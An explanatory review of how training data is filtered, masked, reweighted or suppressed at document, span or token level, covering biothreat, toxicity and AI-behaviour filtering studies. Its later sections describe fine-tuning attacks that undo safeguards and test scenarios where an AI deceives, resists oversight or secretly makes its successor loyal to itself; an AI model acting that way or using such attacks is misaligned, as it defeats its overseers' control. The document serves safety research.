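# Document, span or token: the unit of alignment interventions on training data

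## How training text can be changed at three levels

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge, and many of their habits, from their training text. That text can include things a developer would rather keep out of the finished model, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, insults, somebody's password, or stories in which an AI system deceives its owners. Before or during training, some methods delete such text, some label it, and others leave it in place but change how the training procedure uses it. Each method applies each decision to a unit of text, which in practice is a document, a span such as a sentence, or a single token.

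The unit and the action are separate choices. A developer can delete a document or a word, or keep either one but stop the model from learning to produce it. Telling the effects of the two choices apart requires some understanding of how training on text changes a model.

### Next-token training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large model with downloadable weights, has 151,936 entries. Given a run of tokens, the context, the model outputs a probability for each entry as the next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, write the standard training objective on that basis. For each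 position i in the data, the loss is

loss at i = −log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the token that actually comes next, and training tries to make the sum of these losses small. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.9 costs 0.11, a token at 0.5 costs 0.69, and a token at 0.01 costs 4.6.

To reduce the loss, the training program computes its gradient, which measures, for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The program then moves all the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The model produces a score for each token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the observed token had probability 0.2, the step pushes its score up in proportion to 0.8. The step also pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability,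 so training on one continuation always trains the model mildly against the alternatives.

Developers run this procedure in stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and offers working definitions of the stages. Pretraining comes first and uses a massive, diverse corpus. Post-training comes last and adapts the model to a target dataset, often orders of magnitude smaller. Midtraining is any stage in between, usually on more specialised text such as code, mathematics and instructions, with some general text mixed in. Reflection, for example, pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, then used a first midtraining mixture of 90% new data and 10% retained pretraining data. Post-training began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token training on selected examples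 of good responses. It continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its attempts receive reward scores. The loss above applies to every stage except reinforcement learning, which uses text generated by the model itself and has a different objective.

### Units and actions

A document is one item in the corpus, such as a web page, an article or a code file. A span is a run of neighbouring tokens within a document, such as a phrase, a line or a sentence. The unit of an intervention is the piece of text that each decision covers, although the arithmetic always runs token by token. Two methods that label or mask individual tokens still make their decisions over spans. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) gives each token a risk label but takes the labels from a classifier that scores spans. *Surprise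 Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) scores short windows of text and, in its simplest version, masks every token that falls in at least one high-scoring window.

Once a classifier, keyword list or other rule has flagged some text, a developer has roughly seven things to do with it:

- Drop it from the corpus.
- Replace it with a placeholder.
- Mask its loss, so that it stays readable as context but the model gets no training signal to predict it.
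- Reweight it, so that it counts for more or less.
- Tag it with a marker saying what kind of text it is.
- Rewrite it into something acceptable.
- Train against it, so that the model assigns it a lower probability.

Some interventions make little sense at some levels. A developer can rewrite a sentence or a document, but rewriting a single token mostly means replacing it.

### One formula for most of the actions

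Most of the list fits one weighted sum:

L = −Σ wᵢ log p(xᵢ | c, v₁ … vᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of a document. The weight wᵢ sets how much the token xᵢ counts as a prediction target. The sequence v is the visible version of the text, which may differ from the original x, and c is an optional tag. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, makes v the same as x and leaves c empty. The other actions change one or two of these settings.

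| Action on flagged tokens | Weight | What later tokens have as context | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | the original text | none |
| Loss masking | 0 | the original text | none |
| Token removal | 0 | a placeholder | none |
| Reweighting | positive, but not 1 | the original text | none |
| Tagging | 1 | the original text | yes |
| Suppression by gradient ascent | negative | the original text | none |

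Dropping a document sets all its weights to zero and removes its text from the model's input. Rewriting replaces x with a new version, and training proceeds as usual. The formula doesn't cover some methods, notably those that control which of the model's parameters a given token may change.

Token weights are fairly common. *Beyond Uniform Token Training* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, uses the same weighted sum to make earlier or rarer tokens count for more. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) surveys methods that weight tokens by difficulty or usefulness, including one that trains only on the tokens a reference model rates as useful. Developers also reweight data without changing the loss, by repeating text. Beam's training went through its code data 2.32 times on average and its multilingual web data 0.71 times, which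 is close to giving the two sources those weights.

The token weights in the loss determine what the model would predict if training went on long enough. Suppose a context occurs many times in a corpus, followed 50% of the time by the benign token A, 20% by the benign token B, and 30% by a flagged token F. Ordinary training pulls the model's probabilities towards those frequencies. When no weight is negative, the weighted loss is lowest where each token's probability is proportional to its weight times its frequency. Lowering F's weight from 1 to 0.5 would therefore reduce its probability from 30% to about 18% (0.15 divided by 0.85). A weight of zero would reduce it to zero, with A at 71% and B at 29%.

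So loss masking can still affect F, although it applies no penalty to flagged text. If a context also has benign continuations, training on them pushes F down. If only flagged text ever follows a context, masking provides no signal there, and the model's prediction depends on what it has generalised from other contexts. In real data, longer contexts seldom repeat exactly, so predictions depend heavily on generalisation in both cases.

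Tags let the model learn a separate frequency for the flagged text F after each tag. F may be very likely after a "bad" tag and absent after a "good" one. The model learns to produce F and also learns which tag goes with it. If the tag token has a nonzero weight in training, the model also learns to predict where flagged text tends to begin. If the weight is zero, the model learns only how to continue after a tag that somebody has supplied.

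Suppression needs more care. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use the plainest version, gradient ascent, which takes the negative of the ordinary loss on documents from the domain they want to keep out. This amounts to a weight of minus one, up to a scale factor. The resulting loss, log p, has no minimum: it keeps falling as p approaches zero. The usual alternative is the unlikelihood loss of Welleck and colleagues,

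unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the unwanted token. It falls to zero as p does, and stops there. Welleck and colleagues devised it to cure repetition. With the simplest way of generating text, a conventionally trained model of theirs repeated 43% of its short word sequences, against 0.5% in human text. Wang and colleagues later applied it to high-risk tokens, in a framework where each flagged token gets either this loss or no loss and every other token gets the standard one.

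Gradient ascent pushes down the score of an unwanted token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, while unlikelihood does so in proportion to p. At p = 0.9 the factors are 0.1 for gradient ascent and 0.9 for unlikelihood, and at p = 0.01 they are 0.99 and 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on tokens the model already considers improbable, which may partly explain why it has a record of damaging general ability when developers apply it to finished models. In the example with A, B and F, unlikelihood and masking both bring the probability of F to zero. They differ in practice when benign continuations are rare or missing, because unlikelihood still supplies a training signal there.

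### What a masked token can still teach

A token at position k in a document enters the loss as the prediction target in its own term, which has weight wₖ, and as context in the terms for later positions. It never serves as context for earlier positions, because language models of this kind block each position from using anything that comes after it. Loss masking sets wₖ to zero, which removes the token's own term. Later terms still contribute if their weights are nonzero, so a masked token can affect training only through the unflagged tokens that come after it.

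Wang and colleagues likewise note that training adjusts the model's internal representation of a masked token only insofar as this helps predict later low-risk tokens. They regard this as the benefit of the method, since the model learns to interpret text that it does not learn to write. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) want to keep medical knowledge out of the model altogether, so they see this as a possible leak. Their token-removal variant replaces each flagged token with a "hidden" placeholder and also masks the loss there. This prevents the model from learning about flagged tokens through context, but it must then predict the remaining tokens from text with gaps.

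If a developer masks every token in a document, the document contributes no gradient, so masking it has the same effect on training as dropping it. Likewise, masking the last 200 tokens of a 1,000-token document has the same effect as cutting the document off after token 800. Loss masking differs from removal only when benign text follows the flagged text. Because filtering a document is equivalent to masking all of it, an experiment that compares document filtering with token-level loss masking varies only the unit. An experiment that compares document filtering with token removal also varies the context of the remaining tokens.

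The equivalence can fail in a real training run. Developers usually pack several documents into one fixed-length sequence. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), a paper on models of health records, points out that under standard attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on its context), a token can then draw on earlier tokens from an unrelated document. A fully masked document could therefore still affect training through a later document in the same sequence. *SkyLadder* (2025) describes the remedy, an attention mask that limits each token's context to its own document.

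In some architectures, a masked document can still affect training slightly. Beam, for example, routes each token to a few of its 256 "expert" subnetworks per layer, and its training adds small loss terms that keep the routing balanced. A masked document still contributes to those terms unless the developer masks them as well. A masked document also takes up space in the training batch that another document could have filled, so two runs of equal length may train on different amounts of useful text.

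### A worked example

Suppose a 1,000-token document has 40 sentences of 25 tokens each. Five of the sentences each contain ten tokens from the target domain, the knowledge or behaviour that the developer wants to keep out of the model. That makes 50 target tokens, and the other 950 are benign.

With perfect labels, a developer who withholds the whole document loses all 950 benign tokens. One who decides sentence by sentence withholds five sentences, or 125 tokens, of which 75 are benign. One who decides token by token loses no benign tokens. A developer deciding on the whole document might also keep it because only 5% of it is objectionable, which preserves the benign tokens but leaves all 50 target tokens in the training data.

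A classifier's labels are never perfect, and recall and precision measure its errors. Recall is the share of target tokens that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged tokens that are target tokens. Suppose a text contains 50 target tokens, and a token classifier has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.8. The classifier flags 45 of the target tokens and misses five. Those 45 are 80% of everything it flags, so it flags about 56 tokens in all, of which about 11 are benign.

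| Decision | Tokens withheld | Benign tokens lost | Target tokens left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 1,000 | 950 | 0 |
| Sentence, perfect labels | 125 | 75 | 0 |
| Token, perfect labels | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Token, recall 0.9 and precision 0.8 | 56 | 11 | 5 |

Researchers often combine the two numbers into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here that gives 1.44 / 1.7, or about 0.85. F1 can also be computed for the coarser decisions by counting tokens. Withholding the five sentences has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.4, for an F1 of 0.57. Withholding the document has a precision of 0.05 and an F1 just under 0.1. An F1 of 0.85 is a realistic assumption for a classifier, since the token classifier of Rathi and Radford reached 0.89 on its test set.

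The imperfect token classifier loses far fewer benign tokens than the perfect sentence decision, but it leaves five target tokens in the training signal. A developer more concerned about leakage could use the same classifier and withhold any sentence with at least one flagged token. Each target sentence holds ten target tokens and the classifier misses only five in total, so all five target sentences would be withheld. The benign loss depends on where the 11 false alarms fall. If they all fall inside those five sentences, the loss stays at 75 tokens. If each falls in a different clean sentence, 11 more sentences are withheld and the loss rises to 350. Using a larger unit can therefore remove target tokens the classifier missed, but it can also turn one false alarm into the loss of a whole sentence. Lowering the classifier's threshold makes a similar trade without changing the unit, since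 it raises recall and usually lowers precision.

Precision also depends on how rare the target domain is. The classifier in the example has a false positive rate of about 1.2%, meaning that it flags about 1.2% of benign tokens. If one token in a thousand belonged to the target domain, instead of one in twenty, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 7%. Results may therefore look better on a common domain than on a rare one. Medicine is common in the educational web text that Rathi and Radford filtered. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and about half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

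The effect of loss masking depends on where the masked tokens are, as well as how many there are. If the five target sentences come at the end of the document, masking them is the same as ending the document at token 875. If they come at the beginning, the model predicts all 875 remaining tokens with the target text in its context.

The counts also don't measure how much harm an error does. Glarou and Jaggi point out that a false alarm under filtering removes useful text, and that under suppression it can also train the model against that text. Suppressing the 11 benign tokens in the example could therefore do more harm than filtering them. A missed token stays in ordinary training under both actions, and suppression counteracts it only if the effect generalises beyond the text the classifier caught.

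### Five questions for every method

The formula and the example supply a common set of questions for methods that otherwise have little in common.

1. What does the model still see? Flagged text may remain as context, give way to a placeholder, or vanish along with everything around it.
2. What is the model still trained to predict? This is a matter of the weights, and it includes the weight on any tag.
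3. What does the model learn about when flagged text occurs? A tag that the model has to predict gives it direct practice at this. Filtering, as Glarou and Jaggi note, gives no explicit signal about how to behave on the target domain.
4. What useful learning is lost? Token counts like those above are a first estimate. The better measure is performance on the retained domain, meaning everything the model should still learn, and above all on subjects close to the target.
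5. What leaks through, and by what route? Missed tokens are one route and masked text in the context is another. A user who supplies the "bad" tag can call up what a tagged model has learned, and somebody with access to a model's weights can train the missing material back in.

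## Removing whole documents: filters for biological threats and toxicity

Document filtering is the coarsest way to change training text. A developer scores each document and removes those that score above a threshold, along with any benign text in them.

Interest in filtering dangerous scientific knowledge out of training data comes largely from concern about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor requests and block some of them. Once the weights are public, users can switch off safeguards or train them away, so it would be safer if the model had never learned the material.

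### A two-stage filter for biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained a set of models from scratch to test this idea (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025; published at ICLR 2026). They targeted "biothreat proxy knowledge", specialist biology that is harmless in itself but overlaps with what a weapons developer would need to know. They measured the models' knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam that subject experts wrote for this purpose.

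The first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter is a keyword list. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to search 15,231 research papers in the target domain for scientific terms that are rare in ordinary text. After a second check for relevance, they kept a term only if target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. Any document with two or more of these terms goes to the second stage, ModernBERT-Large, a small classifier fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. The whole pipeline added less than 1% to the training computation.

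A single suspect passage can cause the filter to remove a much longer document, such as a book chapter. The classifier reads at most 8,192 tokens at once, so the pipeline splits longer documents into chunks and drops the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. The keyword rule is probably biased against long documents too, since they have more chances to contain two listed terms.

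The "strong" filter drops every document the keyword list catches, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The "weak" filter treats pretraining data the same way but uses both stages for midtraining data, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much, setting the classifier's threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together would have removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. So by the classifier's scores, about eight in nine of the documents that the keyword list removed from pretraining were more likely benign than not.

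In the printed samples, the weak filter wrongly dropped a market report on oil prices that mentions a new COVID variant, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering. Most of the material it removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was probably benign. A filter that removed smaller units of text might have made the same mistakes about individual words, but it would have kept most of the basketball entry.

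### What the filtered models did not learn

The models have 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data with more science and instructions. The filtered runs used some of their remaining text twice to keep the amount of training equal.

Always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, while guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone, which left 868. They also made a "cloze" version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

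| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| keywords (strong) | keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| keywords (weak) | keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| keywords and classifier | keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| keywords and classifier | keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

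Every filter brought the model down to about chance on the cloze version. On the multiple-choice version, the unfiltered model beat guessing by 18 points, and the strong filter removed 7.6 of them. Some of the remaining advantage may be test-taking skill, since a model trained on ordinary biology can sometimes eliminate wrong answers. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the drop. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on another 98,764 multiple-choice items, the weakly filtered and unfiltered models each gained about two points.

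The general scores hardly changed, except on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. The weakly filtered model scored 54% on it and the unfiltered model 47%, which explains most of the weakly filtered model's higher average. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score is 52%, so much of the apparent benefit may be noise.

The filter's effect on neighbouring subjects is harder to judge. Performance on high-school and college biology fell only slightly. But O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of that test because both overlap with the target domain, and these are the benign subjects the filter was most likely to damage.

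*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a cleaner separation in a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Models trained without viral proteins were worse at predicting viral proteins but no worse at predicting others. The effect grew with model size, from 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Viral and non-viral proteins are presumably easier to tell apart than dangerous and harmless web pages.

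### Resistance to fine-tuning

The main argument for filtering concerns attackers who have the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers apply after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains a small set of additional weights to scramble the model's internal processing of harmful text while leaving its processing of benign text intact. The team also tested circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke unwanted answers and then trains the model against them.

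Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did better on multiple choice and held up better when a prompt contained 16 worked examples, while filtering did better on the cloze test and held up better against prompts automatically optimised to draw out correct answers.

The approaches differed in how well they withstood adversarial fine-tuning. The attack trained each model on papers from the target domain for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models learned from the attack but still performed well below the unfiltered model.

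Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology also quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Circuit breaking probably failed because it leaves the knowledge in the weights and only obstructs the model's use of it, so a small change to the weights can restore access. An attacker would have to teach a filtered model the subject to get the same result.

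How much protection this gives depends on how hard the teaching material is to get. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the bottleneck, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Their argument seems stronger for knowledge that few people have written down than for the published literature, the source of their own attack data.

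Besides filtering, O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately false biology to the midtraining data. These documents slowed relearning slightly on one test, but on the others they more often raised the model's scores than lowered them. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the model more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped it guess.

### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

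A filtered model can still use the missing knowledge if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on the questions with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract in this way, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

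Filtering by a different unit would not stop a model from answering from a passage in the prompt. The unit determines which facts the model learns from the training text, but answering from a passage depends mainly on reading ability, which a model practises whenever it uses an earlier sentence to predict a later one, on any subject. A filter that removed only sentences or tokens would leave more of the surrounding biology in the corpus, and might make the model better at reading a virology abstract. Removing enough biology to stop the model from following the abstract would also remove most of the biology the developer wanted to keep. Circuit breaking works here because it acts on the topic wherever the text comes from, including the prompt, but fine-tuning removes this part of the defence.

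A model's ignorance might still slow an attacker down. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that human experts search the web for technical answers more effectively than novices do, and that the same may be true of language models. The paper reports no known direct test of this on large models.

O'Brien and colleagues played down the problem in *Deep Ignorance*, arguing that a person with a search tool could look up the same pages without the model. O'Brien (2026), writing on the forum LessWrong, has since withdrawn that argument because AI agents now greatly help even people who already have the tools and skills. O'Brien now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the original paper "painted a too rosy picture". A reader commenting on the posts added that a capable model might work out missing facts from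 general physics and chemistry, and that a developer could prevent this only by removing abilities that make the model useful.

The same limit can help a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a filtered model and then connect it to a database of the removed material for vetted users only.

### Classifier quality and filter quality

Researchers at Anthropic ran a related experiment at about the same time. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They too scored each document and dropped it if it exceeded a threshold. Most of their effort went into the classifier, and they compared six:

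- a small language model that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with written instructions on what to flag
- the same model with a second set of instructions
- a "holdout loss" method, which flags a document if a model specialised in harmful text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does
- a very cheap classifier based on pairs of adjacent words
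- a list of suspicious names, scored by how densely they occur in the document

No labelled documents existed, so Chen and colleagues had language models write harmless and harmful ones. On these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an F1 of 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94. Running Sonnet over the entire corpus would have cost too much, so they scanned the corpus with the small model and tried adding either Sonnet or the list of names as a further check.

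The ranking did not hold on real pretraining data. Adding the list brought no consistent benefit, and with the larger model added, the filter slightly increased harmful knowledge instead of reducing it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the synthetic documents differed too much from real web pages. A high F1 on a test set, like those in the worked example above, may therefore poorly predict how a filter affects a trained model.

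In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. The small classifier alone reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the margin over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction they report. The same calculation for the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*, on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, gives a 46% reduction. The comparison is loose because the two studies cover different hazards and their unfiltered models started at different levels. Results from a model that starts only nine points above chance are also weak evidence about filtering in models that know the subject well.

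At the threshold they chose, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or natural science. With more aggressive thresholds, performance fell mainly in chemistry and biology, the benign subjects closest to the target. They did not test whether fine-tuning or prompting could restore the missing knowledge, and recommended that later work do so.

### Toxicity filters and the loss of recognition

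Filters for insults and hate speech are older, and their results are less encouraging. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined a well-known web corpus that excluded every page containing a word from a list of banned terms. This filter removed benign text as well as offensive text, and it removed text in minority dialects of English at a higher rate than other text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) found that filtering training data by toxicity score reduced models' coverage of marginalised groups and their dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) found similar harm from several methods of making models less toxic.

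These experiments are five years old and used much smaller models and cruder classifiers than developers have now, but the mechanism is general. A classifier learns to associate certain words with abuse, and some of those words are also common in a particular group's everyday speech or in articles about how others treat that group. Filtering whole documents makes the error worse, because one such word can remove a full page of ordinary writing. O'Brien and colleagues still list cultural bias among the difficulties of filtering web text.

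Filtering has a second side effect, even when the labels are right. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) found that removing toxic text from training data made models produce less of it, but also made them worse at identifying it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li et al., 2025) makes a stronger claim, as summarised in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), that pretraining on toxic data gives a model a better internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in post-training. This is one reason to consider masking toxic sentences, which keeps them visible as context. Filtering single tokens may also do less damage to a model's ability to recognise and refuse harmful requests, since the rest of the document stays in training.

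O'Brien and colleagues tested this by trying to make two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025) comply with harmful requests. Both models had gone through instruction training, but only one had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the other to make comply by fine-tuning, and it was much easier to make comply by putting examples of compliance in the prompt.

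To reconcile this with their own results, O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently. A specific scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that has not read them can't easily come up with it. Rudeness or willingness to help with a bad request requires no special information, so a model can learn it from a few examples, and one that has seldom seen such behaviour may be less able to recognise and resist it. The evidence fits this hypothesis, but the toxicity and biology experiments differ in model size, training and measures of success, as well as in what the filters removed.

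### Filtering when compute is plentiful

Any filter also reduces the amount of text available for training. Mohri and colleagues tested whether filtering is worth that loss, using quality filters, which aim to remove badly written, repetitive or foreign-language pages rather than dangerous ones. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and applied five standard filters that kept between 2% and 50% of it. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, going over the text many times. Small models did best on filtered text, but from 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the unfiltered sample eventually outperformed those trained on any of the five filtered versions.

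Even adding documents with their words in random order improved a model with 330 million parameters, once it had trained for long enough. The quantity added was twice that of the original sample. Mohri and colleagues think the model still learns from such documents which words tend to occur together.

They project that, for the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, dropping the filter would start to help at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. They expect filtering to remain important where compute is the limiting factor.

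The result doesn't count against filtering for safety, because Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predict general text. Accurate text about pathogens may well improve that prediction, but a developer removes it for safety. Quality and safety filters also remove different amounts of text. The corpus in *Deep Ignorance* had already been through a quality filter that keeps 1% to 2% of the raw archive, and the strong biology filter removed about 8% of the remaining documents.

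The experiments may still matter for safety filters. Documents that a filter drops by mistake could be more useful to a large model than their quality suggests. A large model could also learn more than a small one from the fragments that the filter misses. Nobody has shown the second effect for dangerous knowledge, but a model that can learn from shuffled sentences can probably learn something from scattered fragments about a subject.

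### What laboratories disclose

When O'Brien and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much, how, or with what effect. Chen and colleagues do specify that they filtered whole documents, but their study describes an experiment, not the training of a released Claude model.

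A more specific case came in October 2026 from Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, adds that Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related data from the training corpus and from its reinforcement learning environments. This description doesn't specify whether Moonshot removed whole documents or smaller units.

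On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. It still outperformed its predecessor. O'Brien called the results "pretty weak", and they are far from the near-chance scores of the biology experiment. This may be partly because finding flaws in a program takes much the same skill as writing or repairing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep its model good at programming.

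Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents them as two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in the same two fields, biology and cybersecurity. Because the underlying model is the same, the difference between Fable and Mythos can't come from filtering the pretraining data. Moonshot can't rely on this approach for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

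## Removing or adding documents about how AI systems behave

Most of the filters above are meant to keep facts out of a model, but a developer may also care about its dispositions, meaning how it tends to act when it has a choice. Web text includes many descriptions of how AI systems act, from film plots about murderous computers to technical papers on models that deceive their testers. When a prompt describes a language model as an AI assistant, the most likely continuation may be one in which it acts as AIs usually do in such text.

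In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this hypothesis, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment after a 2025 essay by the researcher Alexander Turner. Their definition of misaligned behaviour includes deceiving people, seeking power and resisting oversight. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner says the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

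### A keyword filter for text about AI

The experiment closely follows *Deep Ignorance*, and O'Brien worked on both. The models again have 6.9 billion parameters and train on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The unfiltered model reuses the pretrained model from that study.

The filter uses only keywords. It flags any document that contains a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common post-training method). It also flags any document that contains both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "AI" or "robot", and a word from a second group, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "goals", even if the two words are pages apart. These rules flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. Tice and colleagues replaced the flagged documents with copies of randomly chosen unflagged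 documents.

Tice and colleagues wanted the filter to catch all 230 documents in a hand-labelled set that showed AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the training data. Because these documents guided the design, they can't show how much the filter misses elsewhere. The filter also removes neutral and favourable text about AI. One flagged podcast excerpt is mostly an advertisement for a free course on networking. The relevant part is a remark that humans would always be in conflict with an equally intelligent species. Tice and colleagues consider the filter too crude for production use.

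### Documents about AIs making choices

To measure dispositions, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions. Each puts the model in a scenario and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Blog posts, essays and podcasts about AI safety inspired 2,671 of the questions, the "Articles" set. A textbook inspired the other 1,503.

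Language models then wrote new training documents based on the Articles questions. For each question, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the aligned action and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The instructions specified a form, such as a news article or a film's plot summary, and required an explanation of why the AI chose one action and rejected the other. They also forbade copying the wording of the two options. This produced 14.9 million documents with about 11 billion tokens. No documents came from the Textbook questions, so those questions test whether any effect extends beyond the scenarios in the documents.

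Adding documents is a kind of document-level reweighting, since it gives their theme more weight in the training data. Repeating existing documents would have helped little here, because natural text rarely shows an AI behaving well when the stakes are high.

The frequency argument from the first section suggests how adding documents differs from removing them. Suppose AIs in a corpus choose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding four aligned examples for every existing example of either kind would lower that share to 9%. Removing every example would leave the model with no direct evidence of how AIs act, so its prediction would depend on what it had learned from other text, such as stories about people facing similar choices.

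### Results before and after post-training

Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents to pretraining and 500 million to midtraining, roughly 1% of each. They also trained models with the documents added only in midtraining. Every model had the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. Its last two columns cover the Articles questions after post-training, without a system prompt and with one that describes the model as "helpful, honest, and harmless".

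| Training data | Articles | Textbook | After post-training | With "harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| misalignment documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| misalignment documents in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 42 |
| alignment documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| alignment documents in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 24 | 14 |
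| filtered, plus alignment documents throughout | 4 | 4 | 16 | 7 |

Filtering alone lowered misaligned choices on the Articles questions from 45% to 31%. Adding alignment documents to unfiltered data lowered them to 9%, although this added only about a ninth as many pretraining tokens as the filter removed. Combining the two worked slightly better than adding documents alone, but the difference mostly disappeared after post-training.

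The filter's effect is less certain than the effect of the added documents. A model that guessed would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is weak evidence of either a bad or a good disposition. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias of this kind, which may account for part of its difference from the filtered model. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the difference could also be chance.

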